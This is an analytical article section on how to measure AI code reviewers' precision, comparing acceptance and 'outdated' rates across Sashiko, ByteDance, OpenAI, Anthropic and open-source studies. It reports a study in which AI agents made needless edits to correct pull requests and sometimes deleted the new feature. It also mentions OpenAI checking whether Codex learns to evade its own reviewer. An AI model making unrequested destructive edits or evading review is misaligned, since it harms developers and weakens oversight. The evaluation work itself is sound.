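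Sashiko's false positive rate is much less certain. The news article *Sashiko* quotes the developers' estimate, based on limited manual checks, that the rate is "well within 20 percent range", with most of those cases in a grey zone. In *Re: Introduce Sashiko*, Gushchin (2026), who leads the project, asks other kernel developers for a vetted set of "officially perfect commits" to test Sashiko on. Lorenzo Stoakes, a kernel maintainer, doubted that the kernel has any, and Gushchin agreed that this was the difficulty.

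In the debate over making Sashiko mandatory for memory-management patches, maintainer Andrew Morton cited a hit rate of about 60%. Stoakes objected that the figure counted reviews, not comments. A Microsoft engineer's analysis, *What's Actually in a Sashiko Review?* (2026), classified 466 findings from 204 reviews, or about 2.3 per review. At that average, a 60% hit rate would mean only about a third of the findings are right, if a review counts as a hit when at least one finding is right and each finding has the same independent chance of being right.

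The analysis shows what the findings are about, but not whether they are correct. At least 9% concerned bugs already in the surrounding code. Four in five reviews had no such findings, but in the rest they made up 28% of the text on average. A finding like this can be true and still annoy the patch's author, who didn't cause the bug and may not know how to fix it.

Readers of LWN also argued over whether false positives do more than waste time. In an exchange with Paf (2026, *False positive identification rate*), iabervon pointed out that a convincing false objection could lead a developer to add a bug. Paf, who uses the tool, had not yet seen it firmly call something a bug and be wrong. The test on 1,000 known faults can't resolve this question, because it didn't track what developers did with the other comments.

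### How often developers act on comments

Deployed reviewers produce far more data than any test set, and companies usually summarize it as an acceptance rate. Sun, Xu and colleagues track an "Outdated Rate" for ByteDance's reviewer:

Outdated Rate = comments seen whose flagged lines later changed ÷ all comments seen

The outdated rate is the share of comments seen by developers during a one-week window that became outdated, meaning a later commit changed at least one of the flagged lines. For Go code, the rate peaked at 26.7%, compared with 35% to 46% for comments by ByteDance's human reviewers.

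The Outdated Rate is easy to collect because nobody has to judge the comments, but a line with a comment can change for unrelated reasons. A useful control would measure how often similar lines without comments change over the same period. The rate also did not track precision during the first ten weeks, when it stayed at about 15% while precision improved.

Trębacz and colleagues report that authors at OpenAI change their code in response to 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. The rate is 53% on pull requests written by people and 46% on those written entirely by Codex. More than 80% of the reactions to comments are positive, though the people who react may not be typical.

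Two studies of AI code review in open-source projects report very different figures. *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?* (2026) examined 31,073 comments by CodeRabbit's reviewer and found that developers accepted 36.4%, rejected 56.3% and discussed the rest. *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) examined 54,713 comments by Copilot, Cursor and Codex and found that about 71% were resolved.

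These percentages measure different things, so comparing the tools by them would mostly show differences in definitions. Cynthia and colleagues count a comment as resolved when someone on the project marks the discussion as resolved on GitHub, which a person can do without changing any code.

Anthropic's figure of less than 1% uses a different measure, the share of findings that engineers marked as incorrect. Anthropic also reports that the share of its pull requests with substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54% after it introduced the reviewer, but this doesn't show how many of the comments were right.

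Anthropic's reviewer makes an average of 7.5 findings on changes of more than 1,000 lines and 0.5 on changes of fewer than 50. That is less than 0.75 findings per 100 lines for the large changes and more than one for the small ones. Large changes may contain fewer faults per line, or the reviewer may miss a larger share of the faults in them. We can't tell which from deployment data alone.

### What acceptance rates hide

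An acceptance rate combines a critic's precision with its readers' habits. Let P be precision, t the share of correct findings that developers act on, and u the share of incorrect findings that they act on. Then

acceptance rate = P × t + (1 − P) × u

Code authors act on 52.7% of the comments from OpenAI's reviewer. If they act on 60% of correct comments and 10% of incorrect ones, the reviewer's precision is 85%. If they act on every correct comment and 20% of incorrect ones, it is 41%. Nobody has published these two rates for OpenAI's reviewer, so the acceptance rate is compatible with either precision.

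#### Easy fixes

Developers may act on a trivial comment and postpone a serious one because the trivial fix is quicker. At ByteDance, the Outdated Rate was 31.5% for comments about spelling errors and 18.9% for comments about algorithm or business logic errors. The pattern isn't uniform, since comments about data conversion errors had the highest rate among the common categories, at 41.4%.

Cynthia and colleagues found that the presence of a code suggestion best predicted whether developers resolved a comment. Developers were less likely to act on long, complex comments. Subtle faults tend to need longer explanations, so a team that trains or tunes its critic to get more comments accepted could teach it not to report subtle faults.

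Suppose a pull request contains five serious bugs and 20 typos. One critic reports three of the bugs and makes three false claims. Another reports 18 of the typos and makes two false claims. If the developer rejects only the false claims, the first critic has an acceptance rate of 50% and the second has 90%, even though the second found no serious bugs.

ByteDance uses the Outdated Rate and precision to decide which review rules to keep. In one case, its reviewer objected to an unexplained number, 100, in some Go code. The comment followed the company's coding standards, but the developer disliked it. ByteDance may retire a rule if developers rarely act on its comments, even if the comments are accurate. This removes nitpicks, but it could also remove important but inconvenient warnings. The rate's final rise to 26.7% came after ByteDance began removing such rules.

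#### Agents that accept too much

When an agent handles the comments, t and u can both approach 1. The acceptance rate then approaches 100%, whatever the critic's precision.

*Fixed or Deleted?* (2026) asked three Claude models to review and fix five pull requests that had nothing wrong with them, and ran each model 25 times. Haiku 4.5 made unnecessary edits in 64% of runs and Sonnet 5.5 in all of them. Fable 5.1 made unnecessary edits in 80% of runs and deleted the new feature in the other 20%.

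The same models left the code alone in all 75 runs when they worked with an external checker that correctly reported nothing to fix. The agents were acting on their own suspicions, not on another critic's comments, and five pull requests is a small sample. But if agents like these revise the code, a changed line is poor evidence that the comment on it was right.

#### Silence and mistaken rejections

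A comment that gets no response isn't necessarily wrong. In Cynthia and colleagues' study, developers replied to only 1,056 (7%) of the 15,652 unresolved comments, most often explaining that the suggestion was incorrect or that they had written the code that way on purpose. Lack of time may account for many of the unanswered comments. Zhang, Oozeer and colleagues cite GitHub figures showing that the number of pull requests grew by 23% in 2025, while the number of review comments grew by only 0.35%.

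Developers can also reject a correct comment. Trębacz describes several occasions when a Codex comment looked wrong but turned out to be correct after an hour's investigation. Even the experienced engineers OpenAI hired to evaluate comments found it hard to judge code they didn't maintain.

Votes on reviews of papers have similar problems. Users of a public version of OpenAIReview voted on only 2.5% of its comments, casting 407 positive votes and 283 negative ones. A model that sorted the negative votes by likely reason attributed 39% to false positives, 17% to nitpicks and 15% to unreasonable requests for detail. Another 22% were on comments the model considered correct.

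Users could also mark comments as resolved, and did so for 41% of those they had voted against and 24% of those they had voted for. Nguyen and colleagues suspect that people used the button to dismiss comments. Counting every resolved comment as accepted would have credited the critic for some comments that users had voted against.

#### Missed faults

Acceptance rates don't measure how many problems a reviewer misses, which matters most when a model reviews its own code. OpenAI compares how often its reviewer raises actionable issues on code written by Codex and by people, partly to check whether Codex is learning to evade its own review. It considers the reviewer similarly effective on both. But if the reviewer overlooks the same problem as the writer, it makes no comment, and the 46% acceptance rate stays the same.

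*AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) recommends treating acceptance as a sign of how developers respond, not as a measure of precision. It proposes planting known bugs in realistic pull requests and comparing reviewers that use the same model as the code's author with reviewers that use a different one.

Later bug fixes can also reveal faults that the critic missed. OpenAI reports that fewer merged pull requests need follow-up bug fixes, but it gives no figures, and other changes in how its engineers work could have contributed. A team could get firmer evidence by tracing each fix back to the change that caused the fault, as Sashiko's developers did, and checking whether the critic had warned about it at the time.
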